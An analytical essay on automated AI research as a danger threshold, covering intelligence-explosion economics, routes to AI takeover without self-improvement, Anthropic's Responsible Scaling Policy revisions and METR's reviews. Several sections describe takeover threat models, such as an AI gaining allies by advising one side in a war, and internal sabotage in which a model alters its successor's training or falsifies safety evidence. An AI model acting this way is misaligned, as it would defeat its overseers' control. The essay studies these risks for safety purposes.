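# Automated AI research as a danger threshold, and AI takeover without self-improvement

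## Self-improvement, takeover and capability thresholds

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include OpenAI and Anthropic staff. Several leading developers' published safety policies list automated research as a point at which stronger precautions must begin. Their reason is that AI that builds better AI could make every other danger arrive sooner, including takeover, in which AI systems gain control that humans do not want them to have and cannot reverse.

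The definition of AI takeover does not include self-improvement, but writers on the subject have paired the two for so long that self-improvement can look like a precondition. The value of a warning about automated research depends on whether takeover requires self-improvement in practice.

### Good's argument and the returns condition

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965, and Chalmers (2010) quotes and rebuilds it in *The Singularity*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any human could. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make,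 provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers's quotation leaves out this proviso, but Scribner (2026) includes it in *What "RSI" means*.

This loop, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then build the next ones, is usually called recursive self-improvement, though usage varies. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note that some writers apply the term to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost everything since the dawn of humanity, while others reserve it for full automation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the claim that AI can assist research from the much stronger claim that a research process can sustain its own improvement. An AI system may halve the effort that one stage of research takes without shortening the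 whole development cycle, if a different stage is the bottleneck.

Good's reasoning supports the claim that each machine can design a better one, but it doesn't establish how much better. If successive generations improve by 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, every machine designs a better one, yet the series levels off about a fifth above where it started. Chalmers describes the opposite case, in which each generation is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast, and needs two years of its own subjective time to build the next. The gaps between generations are then two years, one year, six months and so on, so an infinite number of generations fit into four years, although physical limits would stop the process well before that. Good's premise holds in both cases, so "unquestionably" was too strong. The outcome depends on how large the improvements are and how quickly they arrive.

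Economists have worked out which quantities determine whether AI progress accelerates once AI systems do all the research. They look mostly at software, because new chips take years to design and manufacture, whereas a developer can run better software on its existing chips almost at once. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work of a given quality that a fixed stock of chips can do. When the researchers are themselves software, doubling software efficiency doubles the research workforce. But ideas also get harder to find. The balance between these two effects is captured by the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles once. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, holds a constant pace if r is exactly 1, and slows if r is below 1.

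An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a field has absorbed 100 units of research effort and an automated workforce now supplies 100 units a year. Each round ends when total effort has doubled, and the workforce switches to the improved software only then. The first round needs another 100 units, so it takes 12 months whatever r is. If r is 2, software efficiency doubles twice in each round. The workforce therefore supplies 400 units a year in the second round, which needs 200 units and takes six months. The third round needs 400 units and takes three months, because the workforce now supplies 1,600 a year. If r is one half, the first round raises efficiency by a factor of only 1.4, so the workforce supplies 141 units a year and the second round takes 17 months.

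| Returns (r) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Gain in software efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 64-fold in 21 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 8-fold in 36 months |
| ½ | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 2.8-fold in 53 months |

Cunningham and colleagues give a more general form of the test. They work in elasticities, an elasticity being the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1%. Let *a* be the effect of better algorithms on the yearly amount of further improvement, with AI ability held fixed. Let *b* be the effect of AI ability on that yearly amount, and *c* the effect of better algorithms on AI ability. Progress then accelerates by itself, with no added people or chips, when

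*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

In the table's simple model, *b* and *c* are both 1 and *a* is 1 − 1/r, so the sum passes 1 exactly when r does. In the general form, *b* falls if experiments need more computing power than a developer has, or if some part of the work still needs a person, and a loop that was accelerating can then stall. Training time can also slow the loop. Chan and colleagues put a large training run at three months or more, which is the length of the third round in the table's top row. A fourth round of six weeks would need shorter runs, or gains made to a model after its main training. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation, the real loop does not yet sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

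Even if returns (r) are below 1, AI systems may advance a long way before progress slows. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* distinguishes the initial jump in the pace of progress from any later acceleration. Soon after full automation, a developer could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, which would by itself make progress much faster. The value of r determines only whether the pace then keeps rising.

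### Takeover and the forms of superintelligence

The standard term for the position from which an AI system could take over is "decisive strategic advantage", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* page adds that this level depends on the agent's situation, so a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, and an AI system could do catastrophic harm without ever being able to rule.

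KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, asked an online reading group on Bostrom's book how large an advantage would be enough for a takeover. One member offered the example of the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated millions. Others objected that disease and local rebels were largely responsible for those victories. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI system could find allies too, for instance by serving as strategic adviser to one side in a human war. That seems right, and it means that a takeover may need less technological superiority than it would if the AI acted alone. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, particularly if they surprised most of the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

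Christiano's condition explains much of the attention that self-improvement gets, since a feedback loop is the best-known way for capability to change very fast. But an equally large surprise from another source would also meet the condition. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, separates the proposition that a sufficiently intelligent system will hold a decisive advantage from the proposition that an intelligent system will try to improve itself. A reader can accept the first and reject the second.

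Bostrom's account of superintelligence allows for the same possibility. He distinguished three forms, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) reproduces his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

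All of these definitions describe what a system can do, regardless of how it was made. Engineers could make a speed superintelligence by running an unchanged human-level model on much faster chips. They could make a collective superintelligence by buying more chips and running more copies (running instances of a trained model). A quality superintelligence is harder to make, but a human team might produce one without help from AI by training a larger model or finding a better training method.

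The forms of superintelligence are useful for different things. *Superintelligence 5*, a post from the same reading group, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching together would be only a bit quicker than one. Collective superintelligence is useful for tasks that people can split into parts. The post also reports Bostrom's view that each form could eventually lead to the others, so an AI system that gained its advantage without self-improvement might well start improving itself afterwards. Its path to takeover would still be non-recursive if the decisive abilities came from somewhere other than the self-improvement loop.

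*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), similarly describes four pathways from human-level AI to systems more capable than large human organisations: further scaling, a change of technical paradigm, large collectives of AI agents, and recursive improvement. Only recursive improvement is the self-improvement loop by definition. However, the pathways can run in parallel, and automated researchers could speed up any of the other three, so the pathways would be harder to separate in practice than in theory.

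### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, introduced the idea in 2023, and companies began publishing frameworks that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to write one. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025, nine of which had capability thresholds.

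A capability threshold is a stated level of ability or effect at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. For biological weapons, for example, the developer first describes the worrying ability, such as giving a person with basic technical training significant help in making and using such a weapon. It then runs evaluations to see whether a model is getting close. These may be question sets written by biologists, or trials that measure how much better novices do with the model than without it. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer has to tighten security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy) and restrict what users can get from it. Most of the frameworks also state conditions for halting deployment or development when the safeguards are not ready. All of this depends on the evaluations, and an evaluator who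 fails to draw out what a model can really do will overstate the margin of safety.

Six of the twelve frameworks list automated AI research among their threats. It is an odd item to include because, unlike a biological weapon, a better training algorithm is not itself harmful. Scribner likewise argues that reaching self-improvement is not a danger in itself. A threshold for automated AI research therefore has to be justified indirectly, by serving either of two purposes.

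One purpose of a threshold for automated AI research is to provide a warning that progress is about to speed up. If it does, models may reach the thresholds for weapons or hacking before the developer has finished the safeguards and before governments have adapted. Meta's framework uses the idea in roughly this way. Evaluators take automated research into account as something that could enhance a model's other abilities, but the framework does not list it as a separate threat.

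The threshold for automated AI research also serves as a proxy for general dangerous ability. A system that could replace a team of AI researchers could presumably write difficult software, carry out long plans and recover from its own mistakes without supervision, and these abilities would help a system escape control. Microsoft's framework lists research automation under "advanced autonomy", alongside the ability to do several days' worth of general work unaided.

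A system can have the skills to speed up AI research without those needed for a takeover, or the other way round. Chan and colleagues argue that AI research may well be automated before most other work, because it is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising training code, from the broad ones that most economic work requires. A system with only narrow capabilities of this kind might speed up AI research sharply but be very bad at deceiving or outmanoeuvring people. Another system might be very good at hacking but contribute nothing to research, so a threshold based on research ability would miss it.

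### Rate and level

The rate of AI progress is different from the level of ability that AI systems have reached. A common measure of the rate is the acceleration factor, which is the current rate of progress divided by a baseline rate from before AI contributed much to research. A factor of 2 means that AI is improving twice as fast as it did in the baseline period, but it does not measure how capable any system is.

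On a hypothetical scale of ability, 100 is enough for takeover and the baseline rate of progress is 10 points a year. Developer A has a system at 40 and an acceleration factor of 2, so it reaches 100 in three years. Developer B has a system at 98 and no acceleration, and reaches 100 in about ten weeks. A threshold set at an acceleration factor of 2 would flag A but not B. A test of ability level would flag B, but it wouldn't show that acceleration had cut A's remaining time from six years to three.

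Full automation of AI research is a level of capability, and reaching it doesn't guarantee any particular rate of progress. Under Cunningham and colleagues' definition, AI research is automatable once AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost. A developer with such a system might still employ human researchers because of regulation or because it is slow to change. Or it might automate all of its research and find that returns are below 1.

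AI could become capable enough to take over without a self-improvement loop in three ways. Developers could run so many copies of a human-level system that the copies together outmatch the people trying to control them. A new algorithm or technique could suddenly exploit an overhang, meaning ability that existing hardware or models could support but that is not yet in use. Or human researchers could build a system that is superhuman from the start, through ordinary scaling or a better method, and release it before they understand what it can do.

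## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, added a threshold for automated AI research to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024. It has changed the threshold four times since, most recently in July 2026. The threshold was at first the ability to do a junior researcher's job, and is now a doubling in the overall pace of AI progress. Most of the changes made the threshold harder to trigger. The largest, in February 2026, also ended the company's promise to stop training more capable models whenever the required security was not ready.

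### From a junior researcher's job to the pace of progress

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) set a single research threshold, which a model could meet either by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic or by causing a "dramatic acceleration" in effective compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic would count an acceleration as dramatic if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew, or was projected to grow, as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024.

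The company estimated that in an average year of that period, training compute grew 4.2-fold, better algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and techniques applied after the main training added a factor of 3. Together these give about 35-fold growth a year, so two years' growth in one would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. The factor of 3 was an informal estimate, and without it the trigger would fall to about 140-fold.

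Anthropic introduced the new threshold when it downgraded an older one for self-replication. It gave two reasons: rapid progress might outpace its ability to evaluate new risks, and a model that could automate AI research might soon automate research in other fields. Anthropic had to show that each model was far enough below the threshold, for instance because the model could not handle a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Otherwise, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. A model over the threshold needed at least enough security to stop criminals and other non-state groups from stealing its weights, and Anthropic would not train an equally or more capable model until that security was in place.

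In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split the threshold into "AI R&D-4", the automation of the entry-level job, and "AI R&D-5", the dramatic acceleration. The split hardly changed the conditions for triggering either one, but it did change the consequences. AI R&D-4 now required security against non-state thieves and a written case that the company had reduced the risk from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level. AI R&D-5 required at least security against states. The company explained in a revision that May that it saw the main danger at AI R&D-4 as a model sabotaging work from inside the company, which better protection against theft would do little to prevent.

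In a note of 10 February 2026 on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, but said that this was increasingly difficult to rule out and that it had to rely on more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped this entry-level threshold. The remaining research threshold covered AI systems that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. As a working test, Anthropic would ask whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one.

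This rewrite did more than any other revision to make the threshold harder to trigger. A model that could do every junior researcher's job would no longer cross a research threshold unless it could also double the pace of progress. Anthropic had also previously treated a model as having crossed the threshold unless the company could show otherwise, but now a model crossed only when the company determined that it had. When the evidence is as unclear as Anthropic had just described, this default may well decide whether a model counts as having crossed.

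Readers could take the February wording to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, which would probably happen much earlier than a doubling of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, ruled out that reading. It also replaced the fixed 2018–2024 baseline with the rate of progress that Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to research. This change makes a doubling easier to reach if progress without AI would have slowed since 2024, and harder if it would have sped up. Version 3.1 made the threshold easier to trigger by also counting it as crossed if models could replace the company's whole research staff. Anthropic considered the revision mostly a clarification, though it acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the changelog.

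Versions 3.2 and 3.3 did not change the research threshold. Version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, raised it again. No later version had appeared by 2 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) last updated its list of versions.

### The test in version 3.4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps both ways of crossing the threshold. Under the substitution test, models cross it if they could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, for example, models that could do all their work for $5 billion would qualify, even if Anthropic had not replaced anyone. The test is still demanding, because models that could do everything except choose research directions would fail it, even if only a handful of people made those choices.

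The acceleration test has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate or faster.
- It is plausible that the automation of research is responsible for a substantial part of this doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- The trend, if it continues, seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

An expectation is enough, so Anthropic can cross the threshold based on a forecast. Zinner (2026) writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic did so in November 2026.

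Because AI progress compounds, doubling its rate means squaring the yearly gain. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3-fold, for a combined gain of 9-fold. Progress has doubled when one year brings as much gain as two baseline years, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. An 18-fold gain, twice the baseline gain, would be only about 1.3 times the baseline rate.

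On the same figures, if computing power kept growing only 3-fold a year because chips are slow to make, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold for the total to reach 81-fold. That is three baseline years of algorithmic progress in one, so algorithmic progress would have to triple for overall progress to double. Researcher uplift (how many times more effective work a researcher does with AI than without) would probably need to be more than threefold, because some of the extra effort would go into waiting for experiments or pursuing ideas that lead nowhere. Anthropic likewise warns that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

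Version 3.4 changed the baseline. To meet the threshold, progress must now be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest extended rate it observed before AI contributed significantly. "Extended" means over at least three model generations, so one unusually good release cannot set the baseline.

Suppose that the fastest rate of progress over an extended period was 10 points a year on some scale of ability, that progress without AI would by now have slowed to 5 because ideas are harder to find, and that actual progress is 12. Under version 3.1, the acceleration factor is 12 divided by 5, or 2.4, which exceeds the threshold. Under version 3.4, actual progress would have to reach 20, so the company is well below the threshold.

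Anthropic made the change with this kind of case in mind. It reasoned that if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the overall rate of progress might well stay constant, and that the threshold is meant to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement". That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but in the example AI is responsible for 7 of the 12 points, so the company already depends on it for more than half of its progress. If the models doing that work were untrustworthy, the company would have a serious problem that the acceleration test would not detect.

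Another weakness is that the test requires Anthropic to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can observe. The longer its researchers work with AI, the less recent experience they have of working without it. The historical rate is easier to check, at least in principle, but the 2024 version measured progress in effective compute, while version 3.4 refers to "aggregate capabilities", which have no standard unit.

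### What crossing the threshold changes

For each threshold, Anthropic lists the measures it plans to take itself and, separately, the measures it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans for automated research include:

- ambitious research projects on protecting models from the world's best-resourced attackers;
- central logs of all critical AI-development work, which AI systems search for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or by other AI systems;
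- systematic assessments of Claude's behaviour, using methods that examine the model's internal workings;
- an internal team that is better at getting round the company's safeguards than all the outside participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for finding such weaknesses;
- regular Risk Reports on all of this, with review by at least one outside expert body.

Much of this work is scheduled independently of the threshold. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company set the goal for its internal testing in February 2026, with a deadline of January 2027, and completed it on 6 October 2026, about a month before it announced that it had crossed the threshold. The goal was also narrower than the plan, covering ways around the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Such testing helps guard against misuse but has little bearing on whether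 AI systems doing research can be trusted.

The industry-wide recommendations go much further. A developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that using or stealing its models would not make even a state-backed team significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about level four of the five-level scale devised by the research organisation RAND. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and show that the models have not acquired dangerous goals. AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind the risk assessment, so the developer should consider whether those systems have tampered with the evidence.

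Anthropic does not bind itself to these recommendations. It expects in general terms to lead the industry, but it offers no guarantee about the safety of AI this advanced. It promises to discuss in its Risk Reports whether it has crossed each threshold and, where relevant, whether it is meeting the matching standard, so outsiders can see any shortfall the company discloses.

Two firmer duties apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross the research threshold. One is external review. If a Risk Report covers such a model and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk, at least one independent reviewer must see a nearly complete version. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that helps oversee the company, must approve them. Anthropic asks them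 to publish their comments within 30 days. They can disagree publicly but cannot block a release, because the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision.

METR had already conducted a review of this kind before Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR reports receiving a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

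The other duty is to delay, and it depends on what competitors are doing. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make strong safety arguments, and its own precautions fall short of theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which even one competitor is careless, or in which Anthropic cannot tell how careful its competitors are. With several developers near the frontier, that is probably the most likely situation.

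It can also be unclear which models these duties cover. The acceleration test measures the pace of progress rather than any particular model's ability, but a model counts as highly capable only if it crosses the threshold. A company that expects progress to double because of models it has not yet built may have crossed the threshold without having a highly capable model.

Anthropic can delay even when the policy does not require it to. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's recent steps as voluntary. He also calls for laws that would set "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but says that halting AI development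 would be neither feasible nor desirable.

### Why Anthropic made its commitments conditional

Anthropic explained the February 2026 rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, the least careful companies would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models and to influence the others, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

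The earlier commitments were never absolute. In both the 2024 version and version 2.1, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving a personal view of the rewrite, an Anthropic employee expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but argued that the company had always been free to revise its policy and had said so.

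The footnote can also be used to argue against the rewrite. If the old policy already allowed for reckless competitors, Anthropic did not need to abandon the general rule to deal with them. The old rule required the company to stop unless it publicly invoked the exception, acknowledged the overall level of risk and pressed the US government to regulate, while the new one lets it continue unless one of the conditions for delay applies. Part of the old procedure survives. When the company justifies a decision largely by saying that other developers' systems pose the risk anyway, it must publish its analysis of the competition and get approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But a promise that lapses in a close race lapses when the company would lose the most by stopping, which is when the promise is most valuable.

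Critics of the rewrite can also cite Amodei's own argument that good practices spread through the industry because job candidates and customers favour companies that adopt them, and competitors then follow. By that logic, an unconditional promise to stop might have put useful pressure on other developers. He adds, however, that the effect is stronger when the company setting the example is in the lead, and a company that stopped would lose its lead. The disagreement is over whether competitors would slow down in response or overtake. Anthropic's argument is plausible for a long halt in training but weaker for a short delay, which would give up little of the lead. The rewrite removed the general commitment to both.

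### The threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings

Another threshold in version 3.4 applies regardless of the pace of research. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for acting independently and covertly. Such systems meet the threshold if they could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The threshold first appeared in the February 2026 rewrite as "High-stakes sabotage opportunities". It took over the concern about internal sabotage that Anthropic had attached to AI R&D-4, the entry-level threshold, so removing AI R&D-4 left less of a gap than it might seem.

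Anthropic expects the danger to arise first inside AI companies. A model that writes training code and helps run safety tests could alter how the company trains its successor, or falsify evidence about the successor's safety. A company whose progress was not accelerating would be just as exposed if it gave its models the same access. Whether a system reaches the threshold depends partly on how people use it, so a developer could cross the threshold by giving an existing model more responsibility, or stay below it by withholding access from a more capable one.

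For this threshold, Anthropic recommends that AI developers across the industry make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out such sabotage. It expects to keep meeting this recommendation itself, but again does not guarantee it. At first the argument can rest on what the models are unable to do. As they improve, it will probably need to include restrictions on their access, monitoring of their work, and evidence that they have no tendency to deceive. When Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally poses significantly more risk of this kind than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

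Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes the argument in eight claims. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the expected harm from the misalignment it knows about is low, and that severe, pervasive misalignment it does not know about is very unlikely. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the remaining cases. Anthropic is least confident about the most dangerous case, in which a model has pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. It considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would then prevent catastrophic harm. It lists several limitations, including that models may be better at covert action and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that dangerous abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.

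## How Anthropic's threshold came to be met in November 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic judged the risk of a catastrophe from automated research to be very low. Nine months later it told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The evidence from those months came from staff surveys, counts of code and a trend line through benchmark scores, but Anthropic based its decision partly on a forecast.

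### The February risk report

Anthropic published a Risk Report that month covering Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models. In one section, Anthropic argued that these models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in AI or any other field. Much of the evidence was private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal suites of AI research tasks, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the model.

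In its original review, METR found that the evidence did not support the conclusion. It thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, because of its sample size, its coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

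If METR had considered only the report's evidence, it would probably have rejected the claim of very low risk. It accepted the claim because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. METR's own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields by itself, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields.

METR recommended better surveys and more use of leading indicators, which appear before a change. A finished model's benchmark score is a lagging indicator of the pace of research, because most of the research behind the model happened months earlier. Surveys and code counts are available sooner, but they measure how much work people are doing, or think they are doing, not how much better the next model will be.

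Surveys are also easy to misread. In a March 2026 survey, the median estimate among Anthropic's staff was that AI had increased their own output fourfold. But in April, the company wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (its published account of the model's abilities and risks) that AI was still "well short of" doubling the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question the staff had answered and how long they had spent on it, and suggested that Anthropic drop such surveys from its system cards if it did not find them informative.

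METR (2026) published its own survey in May. Respondents said AI tools had made them three times as fast, at the median, but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. People can finish many more tasks without producing much more value if the extra tasks matter less. Even the lower figures may be too high. In early 2025, METR ran a trial that randomly assigned open-source developers tasks to do with or without AI. The developers believed AI had sped them up by about 20%, but it had slowed them down by about 20%.

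### From lines of code to researcher uplift

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June, measured engineers' output instead of relying on employees' impressions. It reported that the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer.

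Tom's Hardware reported further figures from the paper. Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code. In May 2026 it succeeded 76% of the time on the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

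These are large engineering gains, but engineering is only part of research. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to work out what the eightfold figure implied for researcher uplift. He gave the analysis as his own opinion, with which some of his colleagues disagree. His simplest model is a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input. If *M* is the increase in code output and *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, then

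researcher uplift = *M*^*β*.

With *M* at 8 and *β* at one half, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The formula assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the other half of the work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would be 3.2.

The Cobb-Douglas formula also assumes a particular degree of substitution between code and other work, but Kwa found that this assumption hardly affects the result. If code is of little use without matching amounts of thinking and experiment design, researchers would move their time away from coding. An eightfold rise in code would then imply that AI had made coding about 23 times as fast, and the time this freed would give an uplift of about 2.75. If extra code can replace most other work, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding. A coding speedup of only 4.2 would then explain the eightfold rise, and the uplift would be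 about 3.1. Kwa could rule out the extreme case in which research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, because code output could then at most double, however fast coding became.

The quality of the code matters more. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. By a rough central estimate, developers in the 2025 trial wrote 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 reduces it to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. Researchers may also have AI build tools they would never have thought worth writing by hand. Kwa settled on about 2.5 as a reasonable estimate of the uplift from coding agents alone.

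An uplift of 2.5 makes research less than 2.5 times as fast, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Kwa used a formula suggested by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the research speedup is the uplift raised to the power 0.55 when computing power stays the same. By this formula, an uplift of 2.8 makes research 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed takes an uplift of 3.5. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March would make research 2.1 times as fast, which seems to conflict with the company's statement in April that it was well short of a doubling.

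### The August risk report

Anthropic's next Risk Report, published in August, described the situation as of 15 July. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this was a considerable delay for a field moving so fast. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said Claude was writing a "large majority" of its merged code and that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

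Zinner adds that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025, but believed its models had since been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. This matters because the threshold requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of a doubling, even if other factors started the acceleration.

The report Anthropic gave METR was less definite than the public version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and told Anthropic's readers that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

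METR thought it plausible that the threshold had been crossed by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not. An estimate of 1.97 cannot show which is right, because the uncertainty is much larger than the 0.03 separating it from the threshold. An estimate this close could hardly have ruled out a crossing under the default that Anthropic dropped in February.

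### METR's assessment

METR reviewed the August report as part of a larger investigation into how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. The investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. While it was under way, Anthropic published *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), in which it described METR's access as "employee-like" and said that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate.

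According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined the company's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased Anthropic models, but METR neither requested nor received access to those models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

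Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result someone can grade. AP (2026) described the finding more broadly, reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

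#### The capability index

The main public evidence is a trend in AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index to combine many benchmarks into one score. A plain average would be misleading because models take different tests, some much harder than others, so the index gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty. It assumes that a model's expected result on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as the model's ability passes the benchmark's difficulty. A fitting procedure then finds the abilities and difficulties that best match all the known results. The index can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models connect the tests.

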